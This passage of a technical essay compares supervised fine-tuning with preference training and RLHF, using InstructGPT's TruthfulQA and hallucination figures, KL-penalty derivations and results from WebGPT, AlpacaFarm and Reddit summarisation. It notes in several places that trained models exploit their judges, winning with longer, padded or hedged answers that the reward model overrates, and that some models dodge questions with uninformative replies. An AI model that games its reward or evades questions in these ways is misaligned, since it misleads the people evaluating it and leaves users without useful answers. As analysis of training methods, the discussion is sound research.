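| With added instruction, true | 43.8 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 61.0 |
| With added instruction, true and informative | 24.2 | 20.6 | 58.8 | 31.5 |

On the basic prompt, the SFT model scored far higher than GPT-3 for truthfulness, but only two points higher when answers also had to be informative. Of its answers, 51.5% were true and 27.1% were both true and informative. The difference of 24.4 points came from answers that were true because they avoided the question, so almost half of the model's true answers told the user nothing useful.

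The demonstrations seem to have made the model much more likely to avoid answering, but also somewhat more accurate when it did answer. If every false answer counts as an attempt to answer, the SFT model was right in about 36% of its attempts and GPT-3 in about 26%.

On the basic prompt, the PPO models almost never gave answers that were true but uninformative. Plain PPO's score for true answers is only 0.3 points higher than its score for true and informative answers, and the gap for PPO-ptx is 2.3 points. According to the automatic judge, PPO-ptx gave true and informative answers more than 2.5 times as often as the SFT model.

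The advantage was much less stable than that comparison suggests. With the added instruction, PPO-ptx gave true answers less often than the SFT model, at 61.0% against 85.2%. Its lead in answers that were both true and informative fell from about 42 points to 11. PPO-ptx also scored lower with the instruction than without it, even though the instruction was to take more care. Plain PPO did better than PPO-ptx in every row, so the added pretraining text seems to have lowered performance on this test, an effect that did not appear in the preference ratings.

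The results also depended on model size. On the basic prompt, the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model, the variant OpenAI calls InstructGPT, gave true answers to 29.7% of questions, slightly below the 32.4% for the SFT model of the same size. For answers that were both true and informative, PPO-ptx scored 28.5% and SFT 26.7%. Plain PPO scored above 50% on both measures. At this smallest size, InstructGPT therefore had almost no advantage over SFT, even before allowing for errors by the judge.

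### Why the automatic scores were too high

Human ratings showed a smaller improvement. Ouyang and colleagues describe the PPO models' gain over GPT-3 in true and informative answers as "small but significant". They thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin in the acknowledgments for pointing out that the automatic scores had overstated the PPO models' gains.

Evans and colleagues suggest that the automatic judge probably scored InstructGPT's answers wrongly for two reasons. First, the answers were almost always long and complex. Such answers tend to mention concrete claims related to the question, and the judge may score them as informative even when they don't assert any of those claims. Second, InstructGPT added many caveats. In the human ratings used to train the judge, caveats tended to appear in true answers, so the judge may have scored answers as true because they were hedged.

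A hedged answer can still be false. Suppose a model replied that nobody can say for certain whether coughing stops a heart attack, because it depends on the patient's age. Under the rules Evans and colleagues describe, this answer would be false if age does not explain why the question is hard to settle. A person who knows the subject can catch the error, but a judge that has learned to associate caution with truth may not.

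Evans and two colleagues, who together had created TruthfulQA, had people rate a random sample of InstructGPT's answers. The scores were lower than the automatic ones in the paper that OpenAI released in January 2022. One of the three, Jacob Hilton, had also co-written the InstructGPT paper.

The judge's errors probably exaggerated InstructGPT's lead over the SFT model too. The judge was weakest on long answers full of qualifications. A flat refusal to comment is easy to mark correctly, and the SFT model seems to have given many non-committal answers. But Ouyang and colleagues describe the human result only in relation to GPT-3 and give no figure for the gap between PPO and SFT, so it is unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed to truthfulness on this test.

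At the smallest model size, the automatic judge even got the order wrong. Human raters found the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model slightly worse than GPT-3 at the same size, but the automatic judge scored it higher for true and informative answers with every prompt OpenAI tried. On the basic prompt, PPO-ptx scored 28.5% and GPT-3 scored 19.3%.

In the introduction to the March version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although they called the improvement small in the results section. They softened "about twice as often" to "more often" in the conference version.

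One result from the human ratings does support a real change in behaviour. When the added instruction asked the models to hold back, the PPO models tended to give true but uninformative answers instead of confident falsehoods, and they did this more reliably than GPT-3.

### Invented information

The other test of truthfulness covers tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text in the prompt. Labelers found invented information in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's. Both versions of the paper feature this result in their introductions. Neither gives the SFT model's number in the text, but a chart shows it as a bar without a printed value.

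The number does appear in a table that OpenAI published with its January 2022 announcement. The rows below come from that table, with the values converted to percentages.

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with invented information (lower is better) | 41.4 | 7.8 | 17.2 |
| Answers appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1 | 88.0 | 90.2 |
| TruthfulQA score | 22.4 | 20.6 | 41.3 |

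The SFT model invented information in fewer than 8% of its answers, less than half InstructGPT's rate. InstructGPT still did so less often than GPT-3. On this measure, training on demonstrations produced the whole improvement over GPT-3, and the later training reversed part of it.

InstructGPT's rate is 17.2% in the announcement and 21% in the paper, while GPT-3's is 41% in both. Averaging across model sizes does not obviously explain the difference, since both sources describe their results as combined across the three sizes. The announcement may report results for plain PPO instead of PPO-ptx, or use an earlier set of ratings, but OpenAI does not specify. The SFT model has the lowest rate whichever InstructGPT figure is right.

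The rest of the announcement's table also warrants some caution. It puts the SFT model's TruthfulQA score slightly below GPT-3's, but with the paper's basic prompt the SFT model scores slightly higher. Averaging the paper's results across its three model sizes does not reproduce the announcement's scores. The table's toxicity scores exactly match the paper's results for the 175-billion-parameter models alone, so the note about combined sizes cannot be right for every row.

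The low rate of invention also does not prove that the SFT model handled source texts better. Labelers marked each answer as a whole, so a short answer had fewer chances to contain an invention, and the SFT model had learned from demonstrations that were often very short. In a separate test where models continued potentially offensive passages, Ouyang and colleagues found the SFT model the least toxic, but labelers liked its continuations least. The researchers suggest that it may have written very short or degenerate responses. Similar responses could have kept its rate of invention down.

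The measure also covers only a small part of what customers asked for. Summarising, answering questions about a supplied text and extracting information made up about 9% of the customer prompts that OpenAI sorted by type. A model could therefore invent more information than the SFT model on these tasks and still win most comparisons overall.

The TruthfulQA and hallucination results are compatible if the SFT model made fewer claims than the PPO model. Avoiding questions made its TruthfulQA answers less informative, while saying little may have helped it stay within a source text. The PPO model's fuller answers would then have included more true and informative statements on TruthfulQA, but also more unsupported details on the hallucination test. The published averages fit this explanation, but testing it would require examining the individual answers.

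Most of the improvement in tone came before reinforcement learning. The share of answers suitable for a customer assistant rose by 6.9 points from GPT-3 to SFT and by another 2.2 points with InstructGPT. The SFT model was already at 88%, which left limited room for further gains.

### What else differed between the models

Even an exact win rate over the SFT model would not measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone, because InstructGPT's training also used the labelers' rankings, which the SFT model's training did not. This additional human feedback might have helped with any training algorithm.

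A fairer test would give demonstrations and comparisons the same labeling budget, which Ouyang and colleagues did not try. They suggest, as future work, training a model to imitate a subset of the answers in the comparison data. A model trained to imitate only the answers that labelers ranked highest would learn from their preferences without reinforcement learning. Comparing it with a model trained with PPO would help separate the effect of the data from the effect of the algorithm.

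OpenAI chose the final SFT model by reward score, which probably narrowed the gap between SFT and PPO, and chose the final PPO models by human ratings, which probably widened it.

Labelers were told to put helpfulness first in training, but truth and harmlessness first in the final test. The effect of this change is harder to assess. Both models were trained under the earlier priorities, so the change does not clearly favour either. It may have hurt InstructGPT more, because PPO trained it directly to score well on a reward model that had learned those priorities. In that case, labelers following the original instructions would have preferred InstructGPT by a larger margin.

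Every PPO model had first learned from demonstrations, so the tests measure only what preference training added to a model that could already follow instructions.

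## Why might judging answers teach a model more than copying them?

Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model trained only to copy demonstrations. This may be because comparisons contain information that demonstrations lack, or because a model learns more from its own answers than from someone else's. Researchers have made four main arguments of this kind, some of which support using comparisons without supporting reinforcement learning.

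Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, makes two of the four arguments, that many different answers can be good and that a learner needs to find out what is wrong as well as what is right. He counts any method with an external score as reinforcement learning, so neither argument depends on PPO. He gives most weight to a separate claim, that copying answers can teach a model to make things up.

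### Many answers are good, but SFT favours the one written

There are thousands of good ways to explain the Moon landing to a child. SFT raises the probability of the explanation that a labeler happened to write. Since probabilities add up to one, this lowers the combined probability of all other answers, good and bad.

Suppose the next word of a demonstration is "rocket", and the model gives it a probability of 0.5. The loss is 0.69 whether the other 0.5 goes to "spaceship" or to "submarine", although only "submarine" would ruin the sentence. Stiennon and colleagues similarly point out that training a model to copy human summaries does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones. A reward model scores whole answers, so it can give high scores to both the "rocket" and the "spaceship" versions.

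Goldberg finds this argument intuitive but unconvincing, because SFT works well in practice. Many demonstrations also reduce the problem. If half the labelers write "rocket" and half write "spaceship", the model minimises its loss by giving each word about half the probability. And training can keep improving a model's answers even after the loss on new demonstrations starts to rise, as it did with InstructGPT's SFT models.

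Copying may also damage a model's existing abilities. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) compares reinforcement learning, using a 20-billion-parameter model to check answers, with SFT on answers from a 120-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning did better on every benchmark, while SFT made the model worse at mathematics. The paper explains that reinforcement learning doesn't force a model to match particular outputs, so it leaves useful abilities alone unless the reward penalises them. But the two methods also used different feedback, and reinforcement learning does not always protect existing abilities. In OpenAI's tests of reading comprehension and translation, performance fell more with plain PPO than with SFT.

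### Demonstrations do not show what to avoid

Suppose every demonstration about medicine ends with advice to see a doctor. A model trained on them gets no information about whether the advice is necessary, or whether it also belongs in answers about cooking. If a labeler compares two cooking answers and prefers the one without the advice, that comparison provides evidence that the advice doesn't belong there.

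Goldberg bases his version of this argument on learning theory. A careless or hostile teacher who only gives correct examples can mislead a learner by leaving out important ones. It is much harder to mislead a learner that can propose its own answers and find out which are wrong.

The benefit depends on judging the answers, not just on having bad examples to avoid. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues show this in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) with a variant of SPIN, a method that treats each demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. They prove that the variant's updates are, on average, identical to those of SFT. Lowering the probability of every answer the model produces has no average effect, because the probabilities must still add up to one. To improve on SFT, the training signal has to distinguish the model's better answers from its worse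 ones.

Goldberg's argument also assumes that the teacher's corrections are truthful, but InstructGPT learned from a reward model that was often wrong. The argument supports training on comparisons by any method. DPO, for example, also lowers the probability of rejected answers relative to preferred ones, but without reinforcement learning.

### People can recognise answers that they could not write

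A model that imitated its demonstrators perfectly would match their average quality, reproducing their careless answers along with their best ones. Comparisons don't impose the same limit. If one of nine sampled answers is better than anything the labeler could have written, and the labeler ranks it first, the ranking contains information that the labeler could not have put into a demonstration.

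Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers preferred summaries from RLHF models to the human-written summaries in the dataset, so RLHF can produce better answers than the demonstrations available to it. This doesn't quite show that people judge better than they write, because the labelers had not written the dataset's summaries and might have written better ones.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports that reinforcement learning on comparisons was more efficient than supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, but only once the model had reached a certain quality. When all of a model's summaries are poor, a good demonstration probably teaches it more than a judgment about which summary is best.

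A similar difference can appear when a language model supplies the training data. *ReSyn* (2026) compares two kinds of model-generated data for reinforcement learning: answers to reasoning problems, and code for checking answers. The model can write a checker without solving the problem, because it only has to specify the rules that a solution must satisfy. The starting model scored 65.9 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Training with rewards based on code raised this by about 14%, compared with about 4% for rewards based on generated answers. Every version used reinforcement learning, so the larger gain came from the type of supervision. But these problems have definite solutions, and a labeler comparing two essays has no check as reliable as a program.

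### Errors can build up in a model's own text

During SFT, a model predicts each token of a demonstration from the tokens the labeler wrote before it. When deployed, it continues from its own earlier tokens. An early mistake can put it in a situation unlike any in the demonstrations, which makes further mistakes more likely.

In a 100-token answer, a model with a 1% chance of error at each token has a 63% chance of making at least one error. If it recovers immediately each time, it makes one bad token per answer on average. If the first error makes every later token bad too, the average rises to about 37. Reinforcement learning could reduce this problem by training the model on text it produced itself.

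Swamy and colleagues doubt that this standard argument applies to language models. The argument assumes that a learner can see its mistakes and learn to recover from them, as a driver can steer back onto the road. A language model can only add tokens, so unless developers give it some way to backtrack, it can correct a mistake later in the answer but can't remove it. The calculation also assumes the worst case, but a base model has already learned to continue a lot of imperfect text.

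Even if errors build up, that is a reason to train on the model's own text, but not a reason to use preferences in particular. People could write good continuations for a model's partial answers, and the developer could train on those with SFT.

### The two objectives compared

Both methods bring a model closer to a target, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the quantity behind the KL penalty, makes it possible to compare them. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over answers to a prompt $x$, it is

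$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are the same, and its value usually changes if $p$ and $q$ swap places.

Let $p_{demo}$ be the distribution of answers that demonstrators write, and $\pi$ the model in training. The average SFT loss is the KL divergence $D(p_{demo}\,\|\,\pi)$ plus a constant that depends only on the demonstrators, so minimising the loss minimises this divergence.

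Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises the average reward minus $\beta D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Without PPO-ptx's extra pretraining term, the ideal solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The ideal model multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to one.

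To see why this is the best solution, rearrange the formula to get $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the reward turns the whole objective into

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Training cannot change the first term, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which means $\pi = \pi^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) both give versions of this proof.

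SFT and reinforcement learning therefore have different targets and measure the divergence in opposite directions. The direction matters when a model can't match its target exactly. Suppose a target gives two good answers a probability of 0.49 each and a bad answer 0.02. One model gives 0.96 to one of the good answers and 0.02 to each of the others. A second model gives each answer a probability of one third.

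SFT uses the divergence from the target to the model, which is 1.24 for the first model and 0.32 for the second. It would therefore favour the second model, even though that model gives the bad answer a third of the time, because the first almost never gives one of the good answers. Reinforcement learning uses the divergence from the model to the target, which is 0.58 for the first model and 0.68 for the second. It would therefore favour the first model, which avoids the bad answer but loses variety because it nearly always gives the same good one.

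### Reweighting the starting model

In the next example, three possible answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The table shows the ideal result from two starting models. The first often gives good answers, as a model trained on demonstrations might, while the second usually gives the worst answer.

| Answer | Reward | First model: start | First model: ideal result | Second model: start | Second model: ideal result |
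|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Middling | 1 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Worst | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

For the first model, the weights before normalising are 0.30 × 7.39, 0.50 × 2.72 and 0.20 × 1, which add up to about 3.78. Dividing each weight by 3.78 gives the new probabilities. The second model also improves, but still gives the worst answer more than half the time. Both models have the same reward and penalty, so the difference comes entirely from their starting probabilities.

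Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, which updates an earlier probability, called the prior, using new evidence. The prior comes from the starting model, and the evidence comes from the rewards. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and $\beta$ is 1. The ideal model then gives each text the same probability that the starting model would, given that the text is inoffensive.

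Without a penalty, the ideal model would produce only the highest-scoring answer or answers. Korbak and colleagues consider this a flaw even when the reward is perfect, partly because the spread of a model's probabilities can show how uncertain it is. They argue that RLHF works because it moves the model towards a suitable distribution, rather than because it maximises reward. In support, they cite a method that gets comparable results by minimising the divergence in the other direction, which is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that their theory gives little guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$.

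InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02 multiplies every reward difference by 50, so a one-point advantage multiplies an answer's relative probability by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. With ideal training, both models in the table would give the best answer almost every time, and so would a model that started with a one-in-a-million chance of giving it. The starting probabilities would still matter for answers with nearly equal scores, since a difference of 0.02 changes their relative probability by a factor of only 2.7.

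Real training can fall far short of this ideal because it can reinforce only the answers that the model samples. Over InstructGPT's roughly 256,000 training episodes, a kind of answer with a 2% chance on every prompt would appear about 5,000 times, giving PPO many chances to reinforce it. If the chance were one in a million, that kind of answer would probably never appear, however high its reward. At a small $\beta$, the starting model therefore matters mainly because it determines which answers receive a score.

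Goldberg notes that a model that never replies "I don't know" can't be rewarded for that reply. He suggests using some supervised training to introduce it before reinforcement learning.

A small experiment illustrates the same difficulty. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built 1,877 synthetic problems about diagnosing failures in AI training, with a program to mark the answers. SFT on 1,200 correct answers brought the model's score on the hard problems to 0.785, while fifteen steps of reinforcement learning from the base model moved it only from 0.311 to 0.314. Fifteen steps is very little training, and the rewards did not come from human preferences, so the result doesn't show that longer RLHF would fail.

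In a larger run of 60 steps, reinforcement learning did not detectably improve on SFT for problems like those in training, and it gained about a third of a point on unfamiliar ones. Sagtani and Garg found that most of the errors left after SFT were the same in every sample. If all the answers to a problem contain the same mistake, none scores higher than the others, so reinforcement learning has no better answer to reinforce.

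Developers can also limit how far the model moves from its starting point by stopping training early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance. The formula describes where perfect training would end, and an actual model may stop well before that point.

### Does reinforcement learning add any information?

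Swamy and colleagues raise a more basic objection. A reward model learns about people's preferences from the comparisons, so it can lose information about those preferences but cannot add any. The language model's own samples don't add any either, because the reward model scores them rather than a person. This follows from the data processing inequality in information theory. It is therefore unclear why a developer should train a reward model and run reinforcement learning when DPO can use the same comparisons directly.

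The objection is about how to use comparisons after collecting them. It doesn't imply that demonstrations would have been just as informative. It also doesn't apply if people judge the model's latest answers, since those judgments add new information, but OpenAI collected few such rankings for InstructGPT.

Under ideal conditions, the two approaches do produce the same model. The ideal solution can be rearranged to give the difference between two answers' rewards:

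$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}$$

$Z(x)$ cancels because it is the same for both answers. In the table, the first model's best answer rises in probability from 0.30 to 0.59, and its middling answer falls from 0.50 to 0.36. With these numbers, the formula gives the correct reward difference of about 1. Any language model therefore defines a reward model through the changes in its probabilities, and DPO fits these implied rewards to the comparisons with the same kind of loss used to train a separate reward model.

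Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF reach the same solution if their reward models can represent the same set of rewards, the language model can represent the ideal solution, and training finds the best fit. If RLHF does better than DPO, at least one of these conditions must not hold.

### Why checking may be easier to learn than generating

Swamy and colleagues did find an advantage for online training. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, starting with SFT. The offline version applied DPO directly to human comparisons. For the online version, they trained a separate reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post from the language model, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a new pair for DPO. Both versions used DPO, so the advantage can't be due to a difference in optimisation algorithms, but they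 did not test PPO.

GPT-4o, the judge, preferred the online model's summaries. Online training also further improved a model already trained with offline DPO, using no new human data. The online model still did better when both versions took the same number of training steps, so more training did not explain the result.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging an answer can be simpler than producing one. In their example of a maze, a judge only has to check that a route reaches the exit without going through a wall, whereas a model producing the route has to learn which way to turn at every point. A neural network might therefore learn an accurate judge from fewer comparisons than it needs to learn good answers directly. Reinforcement learning then looks for answers that the judge scores highly, which excludes many models that would fit the comparisons but perform badly on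 new prompts. The later abstract of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* describes the benefit as "requiring less data".

This explanation is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits how much information the comparisons contain but not how well a method uses it. It assumes that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. Swamy and colleagues cite several possible reasons for this and leave open which is correct.

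*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a paper on choosing actions with a learned verifier, cites a mathematical result that gives some support to the argument that SFT has trouble when there are many good answers. When experts solve a problem in varied ways, imitating them leaves a gap in reward that shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the amount of expert data. The expected error of a verifier trained on scores for those solutions shrinks roughly as $1/n$. With four times as much data, the first bound halves and the second falls to about a quarter. The verifier's bound also grows with the length of the task, so its advantage is guaranteed only with enough data. The result also assumes that the solutions come with scores, which ordinary demonstrations don't include.

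Swamy and colleagues tested other explanations. Nearly tripling the training set with more prompts barely changed the win rate, which suggests that extra samples don't help just by making optimisation easier. Online training still improved the offline model when all the comparisons came from one SFT model, which suggests that its advantage doesn't depend on reward models benefiting from more varied data. A reward model much smaller than the language model was also nearly as good at picking the best of many samples as a reward model the same size as the language model, as one would expect if summaries are easier to judge than to write.

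### When the advantage should disappear

If this explanation is right, online training should stop helping when generating an answer is no harder than judging it. Swamy and colleagues first tested this on two-word summaries, using GPT-4o to produce the comparisons and judge the results. Online training improved the win rate by only about one percentage point.

The other test used full-length summaries but replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how closely a summary's wording follows a reference summary. To judge well by this measure, a model would in effect have to know the reference summary, which it could then copy. Online training brought no improvement, although another pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

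The two-word result would also be expected if online training mainly prevented errors from building up, since errors can't build up much over two words. The ROUGE-L result is harder to explain this way because the summaries were still full length, so it is better evidence that the difficulty of judging matters, though it comes from a single task with an artificial reward.

The advantage should also disappear with unlimited comparisons, because the data would then be enough to learn good answers directly. But when Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of data, the gap in win rate stayed at about 10 to 12 points. They suggest that even the full dataset was far too small for the gap to close. They also predict a larger advantage on longer tasks that require planning, but they did not test this.

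*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) challenges part of this account. Swamy and colleagues had found that separate reward models predicted preferences better than the rewards implied by a language model's probabilities, and suggested that the language model has the harder job because it must also learn to generate. Razin and colleagues tested this idea on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. These are easy to check but generally hard to find.

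On new examples, the implied rewards picked the correct route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. Yet the language model that defined those rewards generated no correct routes, so it had learned to judge routes without learning to generate them. The need to generate therefore cannot by itself explain why implied rewards are often less accurate than separate reward models.

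Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to wording, because raising the implied reward of one answer may not raise the reward of a paraphrase, and can lower it. They trained both types of reward model from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The implied rewards were less reliable than the other type when answers were paraphrased or translated, but did about as well or better on mathematics and code. This resembles the complaint that SFT depends too much on the exact words of a demonstration, although these models had learned from comparisons.

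The result makes it less certain why online training produced better summaries, but it does not undermine the main finding that the summaries were better. It may even help explain that finding, since a model that judges better than it generates has room to improve by sampling answers and keeping the good ones.

Other theoretical work has not found one method that is always best. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, show that RLHF, DPO or an online form of DPO can each perform best, depending on what the reward model and the language model cannot represent. They also construct a case in which RLHF needs far fewer samples than DPO. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistical theory, adds that the best choice also depends on how much data is available.

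## Do other experiments find that preference training beats demonstrations on helpfulness?

Judges have favored preference-trained models over demonstration-trained ones at summarizing Reddit posts, answering questions with a web browser, and following general instructions. In the two experiments most like OpenAI's, the preference-trained model wins about 60% of the time, close to the lower estimate for InstructGPT. Longer answers explain part of this lead, and the preference-trained models had usually also received more human labor.

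### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues trained their supervised baseline on summaries that Reddit users had added to their own posts. They kept about 123,000 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length on the results. Hired labelers supplied about 65,000 comparisons for the preference training. In the final test, labelers compared each model's summaries with the ones the Reddit users had written.

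Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. If preferences combine like Elo ratings, labelers would prefer the small RLHF model's summaries to the large supervised model's about 67% of the time. Labelers also gave full marks to 45% of the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model, compared with 20% for the supervised model of that size and 23% for the Reddit users. The RLHF model improved most on coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary included.

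The design favored RLHF in one respect, because only the comparisons reflected the labelers' instructions. Those instructions put capturing the essence of the post first, then clarity and accuracy, whereas Reddit users had written their summaries for other Reddit users. If the labelers had written summaries under the same instructions, a supervised model might have learned much of what they wanted.

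### Questions answered with a web browser

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by giving demonstrators and judges much the same criteria, namely that answers should be relevant, coherent and supported by trustworthy references. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models to answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" using a text-only web browser. The model searches Bing, follows links and quotes passages, then writes an answer that cites them. People using the same browser supplied about 6,000 demonstrations. The researchers also collected about 21,500 comparisons between model answers and trained the reward model on about 16,000 of them.

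The researchers began with SFT, which they call behavior cloning, and then used the reward model in two ways. First, they ran PPO on the 175-billion-parameter model, and judges preferred its answers to the SFT model's 58% of the time. Second, they used best-of-n sampling, which does not change the model. They sampled 64 answers to each question from the SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward. Judges preferred these answers to the SFT model's usual ones 68% of the time. Combining PPO with best-of-n sampling brought little further benefit.

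Best-of-64 uses far more computation per question than a model that answers once, so its 68% doesn't measure better training. Nakano and colleagues also point out that browsing is unpredictable, and a model with many attempts can visit more websites and benefit from hindsight. Another possible reason is that the reward model had learned mostly from SFT and best-of-n answers, and may have been less reliable on PPO's.

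The size of PPO's advantage depended heavily on how well the researchers tuned the SFT baseline. They used human evaluations and reward scores to choose its number of training epochs and its sampling temperature, which controls how random its outputs are. This tuning alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between SFT and reinforcement learning. A comparison with a poorly tuned SFT model could therefore show a large gain that has little to do with preferences.

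Judges preferred the best-of-64 answers to those written by the demonstrators 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues take this as a sign that human feedback was essential, although they say a model trained only to imitate the demonstrators might also be preferred more than half the time if its answers were more consistent than theirs.

On TruthfulQA, people judged 75% of the answers from WebGPT's best-of-64 model true and 54% both true and informative. WebGPT did better than GPT-3 at every size tested. It also almost always tried to answer, whereas the largest GPT-3 model, with a prompt that encouraged caution, replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions. But WebGPT could search the web, unlike GPT-3, and the paper gives no TruthfulQA score for SFT alone, so the result does not show whether using human preferences made the answers truer.

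### General instructions

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, ran a smaller public counterpart to the InstructGPT experiment. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 10,000 examples from the Alpaca collection, then had crowdworkers compare pairs of answers that the resulting model gave to another 10,000 instructions. The final test used 805 instructions from five public datasets. Judges compared each model's answers with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model trained with PPO.

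The researchers also built a cheaper version of the experiment in which language models replaced the crowdworkers. The simulated judgments matched the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person's did (66%). The table's last column shows results when language models supplied both the training comparisons and the final judgments. All figures in the table are percentage win rates against Davinci003.

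| Method | Human feedback and judges | Simulated feedback and judges |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA without fine-tuning | 6.5 | 11.3 |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 44.3 | 36.7 |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 40.7 | 39.2 |
| SFT, then more SFT on the preferred answer in each pair | 37.9 | 36.6 |
| SFT, then more SFT on best-of-n answers | 45.7 | 41.9 |
| SFT with best-of-1024 sampling | 50.7 | 45.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | not tested | 46.8 |
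| SFT, then PPO | 55.1 | 46.8 |

SFT produced most of the improvement, raising the human win rate from 6.5% to 44.3%. PPO then raised it to 55.1%. On the Elo assumption, people would prefer the PPO model to the SFT model about 61% of the time. That is close to the 58% for PPO in WebGPT and the 60% that InstructGPT's comparisons with FLAN suggest, although the models and tasks were quite different.

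Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 52,000 did not help. The model did slightly worse with human judges and slightly better with simulated ones. This is probably because Davinci003 wrote the answers in Alpaca's demonstrations. A model that copied them perfectly would win only about 50% of its comparisons with Davinci003, so SFT, at 44%, had little room to improve. PPO exceeded 50%. SFT might have too with better demonstrations, but the experiment did not test this.

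How much PPO improved on SFT also depended on the source of the comparisons. When people judged the finished models, PPO trained on human comparisons won 55% of the time, and PPO trained on comparisons from a single GPT-4 prompt won 50%. PPO trained on comparisons from the standard simulated judges, whose verdicts the researchers had deliberately made inconsistent, won 43%, no better than SFT.

### How much of the gain is length?

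The average answer in AlpacaFarm grew from 278 characters after SFT to about 640 after PPO. (The paper gives the second figure in tokens, but that can't be right because answers were limited to 300 tokens.) When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model listed them in one sentence, and the PPO model wrote a numbered list with an explanation of each. Both crowdworkers and simulated judges tended to prefer longer answers.

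This preference probably explains why human judges in the same experiment rated the 7-billion-parameter PPO model above ChatGPT, at 55.1% against 52.9%. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. On AlpacaEval, a similar test without that limit, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons with Davinci003 and the PPO model won 44%.

A reward model can favor longer text more than people do. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries by editing them, then checked how often a reward model scored the edited version higher and how often other labelers preferred it. When an edit made the summary longer, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher 89% of the time, and people preferred it at the same rate. When an edit made the summary shorter, the rates were 66% for the reward model and 76% for people. PPO training would therefore have favored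 longer summaries even in some cases where people would have preferred a shorter one.

To estimate how much summary length affected their results, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted labelers' choices from the models' identities and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. They used it to calculate the win rate at equal lengths. This adjustment lowered the RLHF models' win rate against the Reddit users' summaries by about five points, leaving the 6.7-billion-parameter model at about 65%. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

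That correction leaves about two thirds of the lead, but the result comes from summaries with a target length of under 48 tokens. Answers to general instructions can vary much more in length, and Dubois and colleagues report no equivalent correction for AlpacaFarm. The correction can also remove too much, because a regression on length cannot separate useful words from padding. For example, an explanation of what causes stress may be longer because it is more helpful.

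Later papers studied length itself. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) investigated how length correlates with RLHF results, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) proposed a correction for automatic judges. *RainbowPO* (2024) explains that this correction also uses a logistic regression, which predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. The corrected figure is called the length-controlled win rate. The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chat Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

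### Recent models

According to the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), the literature still lacked a comprehensive comparison of how RLHF and SFT models scale. Much of the newer evidence comes from papers that propose a training algorithm and report the starting model's score only as a baseline. These papers use language models as judges, and many use DPO instead of reinforcement learning, but they do control for response length.

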